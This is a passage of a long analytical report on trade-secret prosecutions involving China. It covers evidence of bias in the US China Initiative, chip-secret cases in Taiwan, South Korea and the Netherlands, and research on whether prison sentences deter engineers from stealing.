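The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same federal court database for nearly the same years. Still, the gap Kim found is probably too wide to be due to chance, given very roughly 100 finished cases in each group.

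### Other explanations for the gap

Inferring ethnicity from names probably does little to undermine the main result. Some people will be put in the wrong group, for instance because they took a spouse's name, but random errors of this kind make the groups look more alike, so the true gap could be slightly wider.

The study's handling of citizenship is a bigger problem, because Kim treated defendants as US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign. Its most striking claim is that as many as one in three Asian Americans charged under the Act may have been falsely accused, but some of the people it counted as Asian Americans could have been foreign nationals.

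"Falsely accused" is also too strong, because prosecutors may drop a case for reasons other than innocence, such as losing key evidence. This caveat appears in the body of the study, which is more careful than its summary. The 26 per cent figure also leaves out the study's 17 absent defendants, all but one of them of Chinese descent. If all of them were guilty, the figure for Asian names would fall to about 22 per cent, still twice the Western figure.

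Differences between the cases are harder to account for. People of Chinese descent made up 81 per cent of those charged with economic espionage, which requires proof about a foreign government. Witnesses and records in China are also hard to obtain, whoever the defendant is. Prosecutors could therefore apply the same standard to everyone and still lose more cases against people of Chinese descent.

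Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they think has at least a 70 per cent chance of being convicted. If most Western-named suspects have a 95 per cent chance and Chinese-named suspects are spread evenly between 70 and 95, the Chinese-named defendants will be acquitted more often even though the standard is the same. The outcome test compares average failure rates, so it can't easily distinguish this from bias. It can also miss bias, because weak cases against Chinese-named defendants will succeed if jurors are too ready to convict them.

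The Sentencing Guidelines recommend more prison time when secrets are meant to go abroad, which partly explains the longer sentences. For a first-time offender who pleads guilty in a case with an $8 million loss, the bottom of the recommended range rises from 30 months to 37. The increase is smaller when the loss is smaller. Kim could not adjust for the value of the secrets or the seriousness of each crime, so the sentencing gap is weaker evidence of bias than the failure rate.

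Kim also found that courts denied bail to 7.5 per cent of defendants of Asian descent and 1.6 per cent of those with Western names. That is probably about eight people in the first group and two in the second, so a few decisions could have produced much of the difference. Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled, which suggests judges could safely have released more people, although they had presumably detained those they thought most likely to flee.

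Prosecutors probably brought weaker cases against some defendants with Chinese names, but neither study can show how much of this was due to prejudice. Kim's earlier article suggests two ways it could happen without open hostility. Investigators who expect Chinese spies may read ambiguous evidence as conclusive, or they may charge early because they fear the suspect will leave the country.

The case of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist, fits the first explanation. In May 2015 a dozen armed agents arrested him for allegedly sending Chinese researchers the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The blueprints were for a different device, which was patented and public, and prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Xi was arrested more than three years before the Initiative began, so it can't have been the only cause of such mistakes.

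### Profiling claims by Yu and Ding

A defendant who alleges profiling in court has to show discrimination in his own case. Haoyang Yu, the Analog Devices engineer convicted over a chip prototype, tried and lost his appeal in December 2025. To prove that prosecutors had singled him out, he needed clear evidence that they had not charged similar people of another race. To prove that investigators had discriminated against him, he had to show only that it was more likely than not.

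Yu had some good evidence of profiling. Former Analog employees had taken chip designs to another company, MACOM, and apparently faced only a civil suit. After two anonymous tips about Yu, the FBI had classified his case as foreign counterintelligence, and investigators noted that he had graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The trial judge, William Young, saw signs of "implicit bias" and said that Yu's Chinese origin had "played a role in part". But the designs Yu had were of possible military use, and Young concluded that agents would probably have investigated anyone who had them.

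The appeals court upheld his decision. Yu's claim against the investigators failed because he had not shown that the government knew about the MACOM employees and chose to leave them alone. Judge Montecalvo acknowledged that it is difficult for a defendant to find evidence about comparable suspects. Only the government has a full record of the cases it turned down. But the MACOM comparison was imperfect, because Yu had already sold chips based on what he took, and it was unclear whether the other employees' files ever reached their new employer.

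Ding's judge, Vince Chhabria, was more sympathetic. Law360 reported that he couldn't shake the feeling that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, though this was not a finding of bias. His remark seems fairer about the espionage charges, of which he later acquitted Ding, than about the theft charges, since prosecutors had also charged Anthony Levandowski with theft, although he left Google for an American company.

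Ding's own claim of discrimination concerned jury selection. Each side in a federal trial can remove a limited number of potential jurors without explanation, but not because of their race. If the defence objects and the judge sees some sign of discrimination, prosecutors must give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Ding argued that prosecutors gave pretexts for removing people of Chinese descent. In June 2026 Chhabria called the prosecutors' explanations "credible, race-neutral reasons" and refused a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026).

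The same rule had a different result at Yu's trial. A prosecutor tried to remove one of two Asian Americans among the potential jurors, could not give a reason when Young asked for one, and withdrew the request.

### The department's defence and its 2022 review

The Justice Department's main defence was that its cases reflected where the threat came from. Lelling said that many targets would unfortunately be Han Chinese because China was the country trying to take American technology. If France were doing it, he said, "we'd be looking for Frenchmen". In July 2019 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau had more than 1,000 investigations into economic espionage and attempted intellectual property theft, nearly all leading back to China, according to a report cited in Lewis's *Criminalizing China*.

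The threat from the Chinese government is real. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) argues that the government coordinates spies, hackers and nominally private companies, and that insiders do the most damage. But Wray was counting investigations, not proven thefts. Lelling also moves too quickly from the Chinese government to people of Chinese descent. Even if Chinese intelligence officers prefer to recruit people of Chinese descent, ancestry has the same base-rate problem as foreign travel, because most of the people it flags would be innocent.

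Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, reviewed the Initiative and ended it in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping cases under the programme's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. The department moved the work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Sidley.

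Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department’s China Initiative* described Olsen's speech as a continued commitment to economic espionage cases, and argued that scientists who had only failed to disclose foreign ties should not face the full force of the criminal law. The department did not drop every nondisclosure case. Tao's trial began the month after Olsen's announcement, and government lawyers defended his last remaining conviction until the appeals court overturned it in 2024.

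### The effect on scientists

Far more scientists lost jobs or funding than faced charges. Thomas reported that by the end of 2021 nearly 100 researchers had resigned or been fired because of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most federal medical research. The National Science Foundation's investigations had led to 24 grant suspensions and 16 terminations. Some of these researchers had probably broken rules, and the foundation's inspector general described cases of people trying to evade questions.

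Other researchers pulled back without having been accused of anything. Nearly 20 per cent of respondents to a 2021 American Physical Society survey had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research security policies, and more than three-quarters of that group said they had done so by choice. Some physicists had stopped writing recommendation letters for students applying for jobs in China. In a survey sponsored by the Committee of 100, half of the ethnically Chinese researchers said they feared or were anxious about government surveillance.

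Gang Chen's research group broke up after his arrest, and he said he was not eager to apply for federal money again. More than 80 per cent of the international students and early-career physicists in the Physical Society's survey had considered working in another country, and about half of those gave feeling unwelcome as a main reason. Many of them may never move, and people who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

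Publication records give a rough check on the surveys. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, an analysis of the PubMed database of medical papers, reports that China's share of international collaborations with NIH funding fell from 20 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2023. Collaboration on other papers also declined, but less sharply. This is consistent with researchers on federal grants having become especially cautious, though the pandemic and China's own research policies could explain part of the fall.

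### Attempts to revive the Initiative

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar one, but the Senate never voted on it. House Republicans tried again in 2025 through the Justice Department's budget for 2026, but Congress left their demand out of the final version.

Prosecutors can bring the same kinds of cases without a special programme. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) described an investigation by the journal *Science* into newer prosecutions of Chinese researchers, and said one FBI official was central to all of them. The site is openly partisan and calls the prosecutions a witch-hunt. It also says Tao was convicted on "concocted evidence", whereas the appeals court found only that the evidence did not prove his statement was material. The article is a reason to examine the newer cases closely,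 but it does not show that the department has formally restored the Initiative.

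## Chip prosecutions in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all jailed engineers for passing on chip technology, some for far longer than American courts have. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, to 10 years in prison, about ten times Linwei Ding's sentence in the United States.

### The TSMC case

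Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the subsidiary of a Japanese company that sells chip-making equipment to TSMC. Tokyo Electron wanted to supply more machines for TSMC's new two-nanometre process. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025. Tokyo Electron received photographs of TSMC documents, including some about the machines that etch circuits into two-nanometre chips.

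TSMC's internal monitoring detected "abnormal access" to files by the engineers involved, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). The engineers had to open the documents before photographing them, and TSMC had a record of that. The monitoring was slow to detect the access, since the requests had begun in 2023.

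Prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming and two engineers then working at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, that August. In January 2026 they added charges against Chen Li-ming and charged another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh.

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court kept Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh in custody during the trial, whereas Ding stayed free until his sentencing. In March 2026, the court rejected bail and electronic monitoring because it suspected both Chens of destroying evidence (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026). Chen Li-ming had deleted chat messages, and Chen Wei-chieh had replaced his phone and work computer soon after learning of the investigation.

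The court convicted Chen Li-ming of five offences. It found that he had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. Wu got three years and Ko two, after both confessed and obtained written forgiveness from TSMC. Chen Wei-chieh got six years. He admitted copying secrets and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied breaking the National Security Act, and TSMC had not forgiven him.

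Chen Wei-chieh had also opened files on TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after two nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* calls it a 14-nanometre process, which would be many years old. The Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals on 30 July 2026, just over a year after TSMC's complaint.

### The case against Tokyo Electron Taiwan

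Prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. Investigators had found TSMC secrets still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. The court fined only this Taiwanese subsidiary, although *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) describes the fine as one on Tokyo Electron.

The court fined the company NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. Prosecutors had asked for NT$120 million, and the charges they added in January may explain the higher fine. The court suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC, the victim, and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year.

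Bruyas reports that the court gave the company credit for cooperating and for settling with TSMC. TSMC told the court that its secrets had reached only Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent. Lu Yi-yin, an employee of the subsidiary, got a suspended 10-month prison sentence for deleting photographs of TSMC material. She was still appealing in July.

### Taiwan's protected list

Taiwan's legislature created the offences in May 2022 by amending the National Security Act. The amendment protects "national core critical technologies", which the law firm Lee and Li describes as those whose loss to foreign entities would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or the economy. The government's first published list had 22 technologies in five industries, Taipei Times (2023) reported. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection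 list* reports that the government later added ten more. Item 19 of the list, which covers chip manufacturing below 14 nanometres, brought the TSMC files under the Act.

The list came out only in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the amendment passed. Chen Li-ming may have made his first requests before then, and prosecutors could hardly have charged him with the new offences for anything he took before the list existed.

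The Act contains two main offences. The more serious is taking a core-technology secret for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. It carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Taking such a secret intending to use it outside Taiwan carries 3 to 10 years. The court's March ruling cites this second offence against Chen Wei-chieh, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone meant to help the Japanese government. On similar facts, an American prosecutor could probably have charged only trade secret theft.

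Taiwanese prosecutors still have to prove that the information was a trade secret as well as a listed technology. Before the list came out, Taipei Times (2023) reported prosecutor Liu Yi-chun's complaint that needing both makes convictions much harder. In the TSMC case, though, the evidence that the technology was listed included a letter from the economics ministry, which is much simpler than having experts argue the point in court.

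A newer case may test the more serious offence. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing chip technology to transfer it to China. A former deputy manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors say they came across the case while investigating an espionage network linked to China's military, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026).

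### South Korea's memory-chip cases

The largest South Korean cases concern Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM chips. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, on developing it. The process leaked in 2016 to CXMT, a Chinese company that has since won about 5 per cent of the world market, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*. 유 also cites an estimate of tens of trillions of won in damage to the South Korean economy. That figure is much less certain than the development cost, because it depends on how many of CXMT's sales would otherwise have gone to South Korean companies.

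In October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut a former Samsung employee's sentence from seven years to five. The man, whom the press identifies only as Jeon, had worked at Samsung for 28 years before he joined CXMT in August 2016 and helped present its 18-nanometre investment plan to executives. According to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026), the judges reduced the sentence because Jeon had collected information on equipment investment without working directly on development, and because he had testified in other CXMT cases. A colleague who presented the plan with him got six years. Both sides could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

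Much of the questioning concerned CXMT's "process recipe plan", which lists every manufacturing step in order. Prosecutors said the plan grew from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, the stage that fires charged atoms into the silicon. Jeon said he had only suspected that Samsung technology was behind the change.

At his first trial, Jeon said that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the plan from memory. On appeal, he said that was impossible. The reversal weakens the argument that CXMT's engineers had simply brought their experience with them, since few people can remember hundreds of exact steps. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reported in September that a former Samsung manager, probably Jeon, had told the appeal court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's. He had a reason to be helpful because his sentence was under review.

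Jeon also confirmed that CXMT had told staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. The company had also told them to send four heart symbols on the Chinese messaging app WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from travelling.

A case at SK Hynix, Samsung's main domestic rival, looks more like the American ones. An employee at its China office downloaded documents from the company's server and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026). The documents described image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone and laptop cameras, according to The Express Tribune's *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026). The employee leaked secrets to Chinese companies while seeking a new job at firms including Huawei's chip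 unit, HiSilicon. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence, according to Wang's *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (2026).

### Convictions and recommended terms in South Korea

Prison used to be rare in these cases. South Korean court statistics for 2021 show 33 first-instance judgments under the law on industrial technology:

- 20 acquittals
- 9 suspended sentences
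- 2 fines
- 2 prison terms

That is an acquittal rate of 61 per cent. It covers one year and few cases, and leaves out prosecutions brought only under trade secret law. But it shows that the long CXMT sentences are not typical of how South Korean courts have treated leaks.

South Korea's sentencing commission raised its recommended terms for sending technology abroad in July 2024. A new category for national core technologies goes up to 18 years, and the top of the range for other industrial technology rose from 9 years to 15. A year later, the law changed so that prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the defendant's purpose.

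Dexter (2026) reports in *Битва за технологии памяти обостряется* that South Korea is also introducing a 30-year prison term for spying. Thirty years is ordinarily the longest fixed term there, so this is probably a maximum that few defendants will come near. The public seems to want tougher punishment for technology leaks, which 90 per cent favoured in a survey reported by 유.

### The Dutch sanctions case

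In July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked at ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip circuits, and at the chipmaker NXP. The court found that he had broken European Union sanctions by giving someone in Russia information about chip production. Prosecutors had asked for four years. The Dutch government had already banned him from the country for 20 years.

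EU sanctions forbid giving anyone in Russia technical help with restricted technology. The prosecutors therefore didn't have to show that the files were trade secrets or that the engineer meant to help the Russian state, the two points American prosecutors find hardest to prove.

Sanctions are of little use when the recipient is in China, because the EU has no comparable ban on technical help to Chinese companies. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) describes a former Philips engineer who copied blueprints for CT scanners in 2017 and passed them to a Chinese competitor. According to IO+, the Chinese firm Guoli still makes X-ray tubes from the stolen data.

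Since May 2025, Dutch law has also made it a crime to pass sensitive information to a foreign power, even if it is not a state secret. The usual maximum sentence is eight years. The law does not cover the ASML engineer's earlier conduct, and it requires proof of a link to a foreign power. A government-funded study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies has since rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference and called for stricter vetting at sites like ASML (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*).

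### How the laws differ from American law

The Economic Espionage Act has no list of protected technologies. With a list, engineers know in advance which work is most sensitive, and prosecutors don't have to argue that a technology is important. But a list can't show whether a particular document is secret. South Korea's law largely avoids that question, because taking a designated technology without permission can be a crime even if nobody proves it was a trade secret. Liu wanted Taiwan to copy this design, which makes convictions easier but gives the officials who draw up the list a large say in what counts as a crime.

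American law is the strictest of these on companies, at least on paper. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee committed at work partly for its benefit, even if managers had forbidden it. Taiwan and South Korea let an employer escape liability by showing it took proper care. But Taiwanese prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary over one marketing employee's conduct, while American prosecutors never charged Uber.

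Taiwan's 2022 package also banned employees in key industries from travelling to China without permission, Taipei Times (2022) reported, though the ban applies only to core-technology work with substantial government funding. South Korean companies can ask a court to temporarily bar an engineer from joining a rival, whereas California, where most of the American cases arose, refuses to enforce non-compete agreements. These limits might not have stopped Chen Li-ming, who moved to one of TSMC's suppliers in Taiwan.

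### Comparing the terms

The maximums below are for a single offence. A dash means that no figure is available for the term prosecutors sought.

| Defendant | Maximum | Sought | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, TSMC | 10 years | 14 years in total, before the January charges | 10 years in total |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC | 10 years | – | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC | 10 years | 9 years | 3 years |
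| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC | 10 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| Jeon, Samsung | 30 years under current law; lower in 2016 | – | 7 years, cut to 5 on appeal |
| SK Hynix employee | 15 years | – | 18 months |
| Former ASML and NXP engineer | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |

The defendants did very different things. Chen Li-ming recruited insiders for about two years and used what they gave him at work, while Ding acted alone and was never shown to have given Google's documents to anyone. Jeon helped a competitor plan a product that the competitor later mass-produced. The nearest American equivalent is probably Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's pigment process and was sentenced to 15 years, more than anyone in the table. The SK Hynix employee got 18 months, the same sentence as Anthony Levandowski.

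Countries also differ in how much of a sentence prisoners must serve. Federal prisoners in the United States usually serve at least 85 per cent of a long term. Taiwan can parole a first-time offender after half the sentence, so Chen Li-ming could be released after five years. South Korea can do so after a third, although prisoners there often wait longer.

Taiwan still looks harsher than the United States after allowing for all this. Wu confessed and his employer forgave him, but he got three years. Peter Kim, who pleaded guilty to taking Broadcom's chip secrets to a Chinese start-up, got eight months.

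## Whether prosecution deters

Taiwanese courts have imprisoned engineers for years over thefts that might have brought only months in prison in the United States. Longer sentences prevent thefts only if engineers tempted to steal know about those sentences and expect somebody to notice the copying. Prosecution could also discourage convicted engineers from stealing again, or stop companies from hiring people who bring files with them.

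Criminologists call the effect on the convicted person specific deterrence, and the evidence for it is poor. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, cites a review which found that prison either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it compared with punishments outside prison. The reviewers warned that their finding wasn't firm enough to guide policy. Specific deterrence matters less for engineers, because someone convicted of stealing secrets will struggle to get another job with access to any.

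### The expected penalty

General deterrence, the effect on everyone else, depends on what a tempted engineer expects to happen. An engineer who thought like an economist would multiply the sentence by the chance of ever serving it:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance of a charge after discovery × chance of conviction after a charge × sentence

Nobody knows how often employers discover copying or how often prosecutors then bring charges, so the figures here are pure invention. Suppose employers discover 30 per cent of thefts, prosecutors charge 30 per cent of the engineers responsible, courts convict 80 per cent of those, and the sentence is 12 months:

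0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 12 months ≈ 0.9 months

The engineer risks a year in prison, but the average over many such thefts is about 26 days.

The example's conviction and sentence figures are close to the historical record. Searle found that 37 per cent of defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008 got prison or house arrest, for an average of 22 months. Averaged over all defendants, that is about eight months each, compared with just under ten in the example. The example then reduces the expected sentence by more than nine-tenths to account for the chances of discovery and charge, which nobody knows.

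The formula leaves out career loss, legal costs and deportation, which can begin at different stages. An engineer can lose a job as soon as the conduct is discovered, even without being charged. Di Liu worked on Apple's Vision Pro headset before leaving for Snap. Apple sued him in 2025 over documents he had allegedly taken. He later wrote that the consequences had "created significant impediments" in his life, and he has not worked for Snap since the suit, according to AppleInsider. Large legal bills usually start with a lawsuit or a charge. Deportation generally comes after a conviction, though a foreign engineer who loses a job may also lose the right to stay.

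The last column of the table adds another invented figure by assuming that the engineer considers discovery itself as bad as six months in prison.

| Change | Prison only | Prison plus cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 months | 2.7 months |
| Chance of discovery doubles to 60% | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Chance of a charge doubles to 60% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Chance of conviction rises to 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
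| Sentence doubles to 24 months | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The chance of conviction can't double, because it is already 80 per cent. If prison is the only penalty, doubling any of the other factors doubles the expected penalty. If discovery also carries a penalty apart from prison, doubling the chance of discovery still doubles the expected penalty, but doubling the sentence raises it by only about a third.

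### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime also suggests that discovery matters most. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews decades of studies and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ adds that there is no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. This is a problem for the simple formula, which gives those chances as much weight as the chance of discovery.

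Nagin relies heavily on five studies of imprisonment. Two looked at young people reaching the age when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Hjalmarsson found that young men estimated their risk of jail for car theft to be 5.2 percentage points higher at that age, but found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing. Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending in Florida. Raphael and Ludwig found no effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.

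The other two studies did find an effect. Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians who had two "strikes", or serious convictions, with people who had narrowly avoided a second. Those facing 25 years or more for a third strike had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower. In a randomised trial, Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that short sentences can deter but that lengthening sentences that are already long adds little.

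Even the likelihood of punishment may have only a modest deterrent effect. A 2024 review published by NSI, a research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity, but says that deterrence effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws that the review cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

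### Whether this applies to engineers

Most of this research concerns teenagers, people with serious criminal records and people who owe fines. Offending usually falls steeply at about age 35, according to NIJ, but the engineer Jeon had worked at Samsung for 28 years before he left for CXMT, and Peter Kim had spent about two decades at Broadcom.

The finding about certainty probably applies at least as strongly to engineers. One explanation for the finding is that arrest brings disgrace and lost income whatever the court decides. A well-paid engineer has more income and standing to lose than most people, and many engineers also depend on an employer for a visa.

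The finding about severity is less certain to apply here. NIJ says longer sentences fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. An engineer who plans a move for months has time to look them up. The sentences in these cases are also short enough that longer ones might still deter. An increase from four months to a year is closer to the change in the fines trial than to a third-strike sentence.

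Police deter crime partly by being visible, but employees can't see the audit logs that record them. A company that keeps its monitoring secret may therefore catch more thieves but deter fewer. Telling staff that the company records every upload to a personal account would cost almost nothing, although a careful thief might then switch to taking photographs.

Punishment is also slow. The FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang ten weeks after the weekend he downloaded the files, but he was not sentenced until almost six years after the downloads. If speed matters as much as NSI suggests, the arrest was probably a more useful deterrent than the sentence.

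The threat of prosecution also can't deter people who don't think it applies to them. The Wire China reported that Linwei Ding's lawyers told the jury he was following a common path for Silicon Valley founders, who often plan a company while still employed. This is usually legal as long as they don't take their employer's secrets. Publicity about prosecutions may do more good by teaching engineers that limit than by frightening those who already know it.

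### What the case counts show

Searle argues that if the threat of prison under the 1996 law stops some thefts, companies can spend less on guarding their secrets, which benefits even those that never report a theft. She calls the money they would otherwise spend "wasteful avoidance". But her article doesn't measure thefts before and after the law, and she says the efficiency of making trade secret theft a crime "remains to be tested". No study yet seems to have measured how many thefts prosecutions have prevented.

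The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of deterrence. Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016), in *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, report 11 prosecutions in the Act's first five years and 124 by 2012, and attribute the growth to more FBI resources and better coordination between agencies. The growth was probably less dramatic than these figures suggest. Their source for the 11 cases is an article from March 1999, when the Act was less than two and a half years old. The 124 is also a cumulative total. Searle counted 95 cases by the end of 2008, so about 29 came between then and September 2012, or roughly eight a year, which was also the average up to 2008.

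Even a real rise in prosecutions could occur whether thefts rose, held steady or fell. Suppose 1,000 thefts lead to 20 prosecutions one year, and there are 30 prosecutions the next. Thefts may have risen to 1,500 while prosecutors kept charging 2 per cent of them. Thefts may have stayed at 1,000 while the share charged rose to 3 per cent. Or enforcement may have deterred some thefts, cutting the total to 750, while the share charged doubled to 4 per cent.

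The FBI has also encouraged companies to report thefts, which raises the number of reported cases even if engineers steal no more often. In 2012 it produced *The Company Man*, a film in which an engineer helps catch Chinese buyers who want his firm's secrets, and in 2015 it promoted the film in a national campaign.

### Apple after Zhang's arrest

Apple's self-driving car project offers a small test of general deterrence. Zhang resigned from the project about two months before agents arrested him. Jizhong Chen, who has pleaded not guilty, joined it shortly before that arrest. Bloomberg's *Second China-Bound Apple Car Worker Charged With Data Theft* gives the dates of two photographs that agents took from Chen.

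| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Apple hires Chen; alleged photograph of a wiring drawing |
| 7 July 2018 | Agents arrest Zhang at San Jose airport |
| 11 July 2018 | Zhang's arrest is in the national press |
| November 2018 | Justice Department announces the China Initiative |
| 19 December 2018 | Date stamp on an alleged photograph of the car's self-driving architecture |
| 11 January 2019 | Colleague sees Chen taking photographs |

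Zhang's arrest came after the June photograph, so it could have deterred only the later ones. Meyer (2018), in *A Former Apple Engineer Is Facing Up to 10 Years in Jail*, reported the arrest and the possible sentence four days later. Chen almost certainly heard about the arrest, since he worked on the same secret project. If the allegations are true and the date stamp is right, he was still taking pictures more than five months after the arrest.

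In a similar case, Tesla alleges that its former employee Guangzhi Cao kept uploading files until late December 2018, before he joined Xpeng, the company Zhang had been about to join. Cao denies stealing secrets.

If prosecutors prove their case against Chen, it will show that the arrest of a former engineer from the same project did not deter everyone. The number of people it did deter would still be unknown, because engineers who consider copying files and decide against it don't appear in the public record. Chen may also not have thought the news about Zhang applied to him, since he gave innocent explanations for both the backup and the photographs.

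The case is evidence only of the effect of an arrest, because Zhang was still pleading not guilty at the time and would not be sentenced for years. The arrest may also have helped by making colleagues more willing to report someone with a camera.

Di Liu left Apple in November 2024, nine months after a judge sent Zhang to prison. Apple alleged that three days before leaving he downloaded thousands of documents and then uploaded them to his personal iCloud account, according to 9to5Mac. Liu called what he did "a lapse in judgment", and the case ended in a settlement. He was joining an American company, so he may have thought prosecution was mainly a danger for people going to China.

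### Deterring the companies that recruit

Companies may respond to penalties more predictably than engineers do, because they can compare costs. Searle argues that a company which cares only about money will steal a design if the likely damages are lower than the cost of working it out lawfully, for example by taking a product apart. Damages then work like the price of a licence. Criminal penalties make theft less attractive, and a company can't serve an executive's prison term. The argument applies less well to Google's supercomputers than to chips that anyone can buy, because a competitor can't buy the supercomputers and take them apart.

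Some recruiters do take precautions. Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos, alleging that at least two engineers had taken gigabytes of design files with them, MacRumors (2024) reported. Judge Edward Davila, who also sentenced Zhang, dismissed Apple's trade secret claims against Rivos itself. According to the law firm Proskauer, he noted that Apple's own account had the chief executive of Rivos telling recruits not to keep Apple's confidential information. Such a warning is easy to give, so it may show only that Rivos had good legal advice. But recruits also learn from it that their new employer doesn't want the files, which could remove much of their reason for taking them.

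The sanctions of October 2026 also cover MiraclePlus, the incubator that Ding's start-up joined, which extends the threat to investors. State Department spokesman Thomas Pigott said trade secret theft costs American industries billions of dollars a year, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Investors with American business now have a good reason to ask founders whether they have left their old jobs and what they brought with them. Investors who deal only in yuan have much less to lose. The sanctions are less than seven weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether investors have changed what they ask.

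### Sentencing to send a message

Prosecutors and some judges assume that punishing one engineer will deter others. In January 2024 prosecutors asked for a year in prison for Zhang, arguing that the court needed to deter other Silicon Valley employees, Law360 (2024) reported. He got 120 days. In papers quoted by the Justice Department, prosecutors said that Anthony Levandowski "did the exact thing that Congress criminalized". Deterrence was one reason Judge William Alsup refused him home confinement.

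The best argument for prison is that wealthy engineers and well-funded start-ups might treat fines as a business expense. Evidence about ordinary theft may not predict the behavior of people who read about court cases and plan their careers carefully. Nagin's evidence is also consistent with some deterrence from short sentences like those most of these engineers received.

But the message depends on what happens after a conviction. The US attorney and Google both said Ding's conviction in January 2026 sent a clear message, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). By September the judge had overturned half of Ding's convictions and sentenced him to less than a year. Levandowski had not served a day of his sentence when President Trump pardoned him. These outcomes may have done little harm if people are deterred mostly by the prospect of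 arrest and disgrace, but they are a bigger problem if the length of the sentence matters.

### Access controls as an alternative

Nagin recommends strategies that make arrest more likely or reduce the opportunity for crime. A company can do both by checking the logs of everyone who resigns and blocking uploads to personal accounts, and these controls work even on employees who don't know about the Economic Espionage Act.

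According to Apple's complaint, quoted by 9to5Mac, Liu didn't disclose that he was leaving to work on another company's product, so he kept his access for the standard two weeks instead of losing it immediately. Apple's rule depended on an honest answer from the person it was meant to stop. Cutting off access for everyone who gives notice would have avoided that problem, but it wouldn't have helped if Liu had already copied the files.

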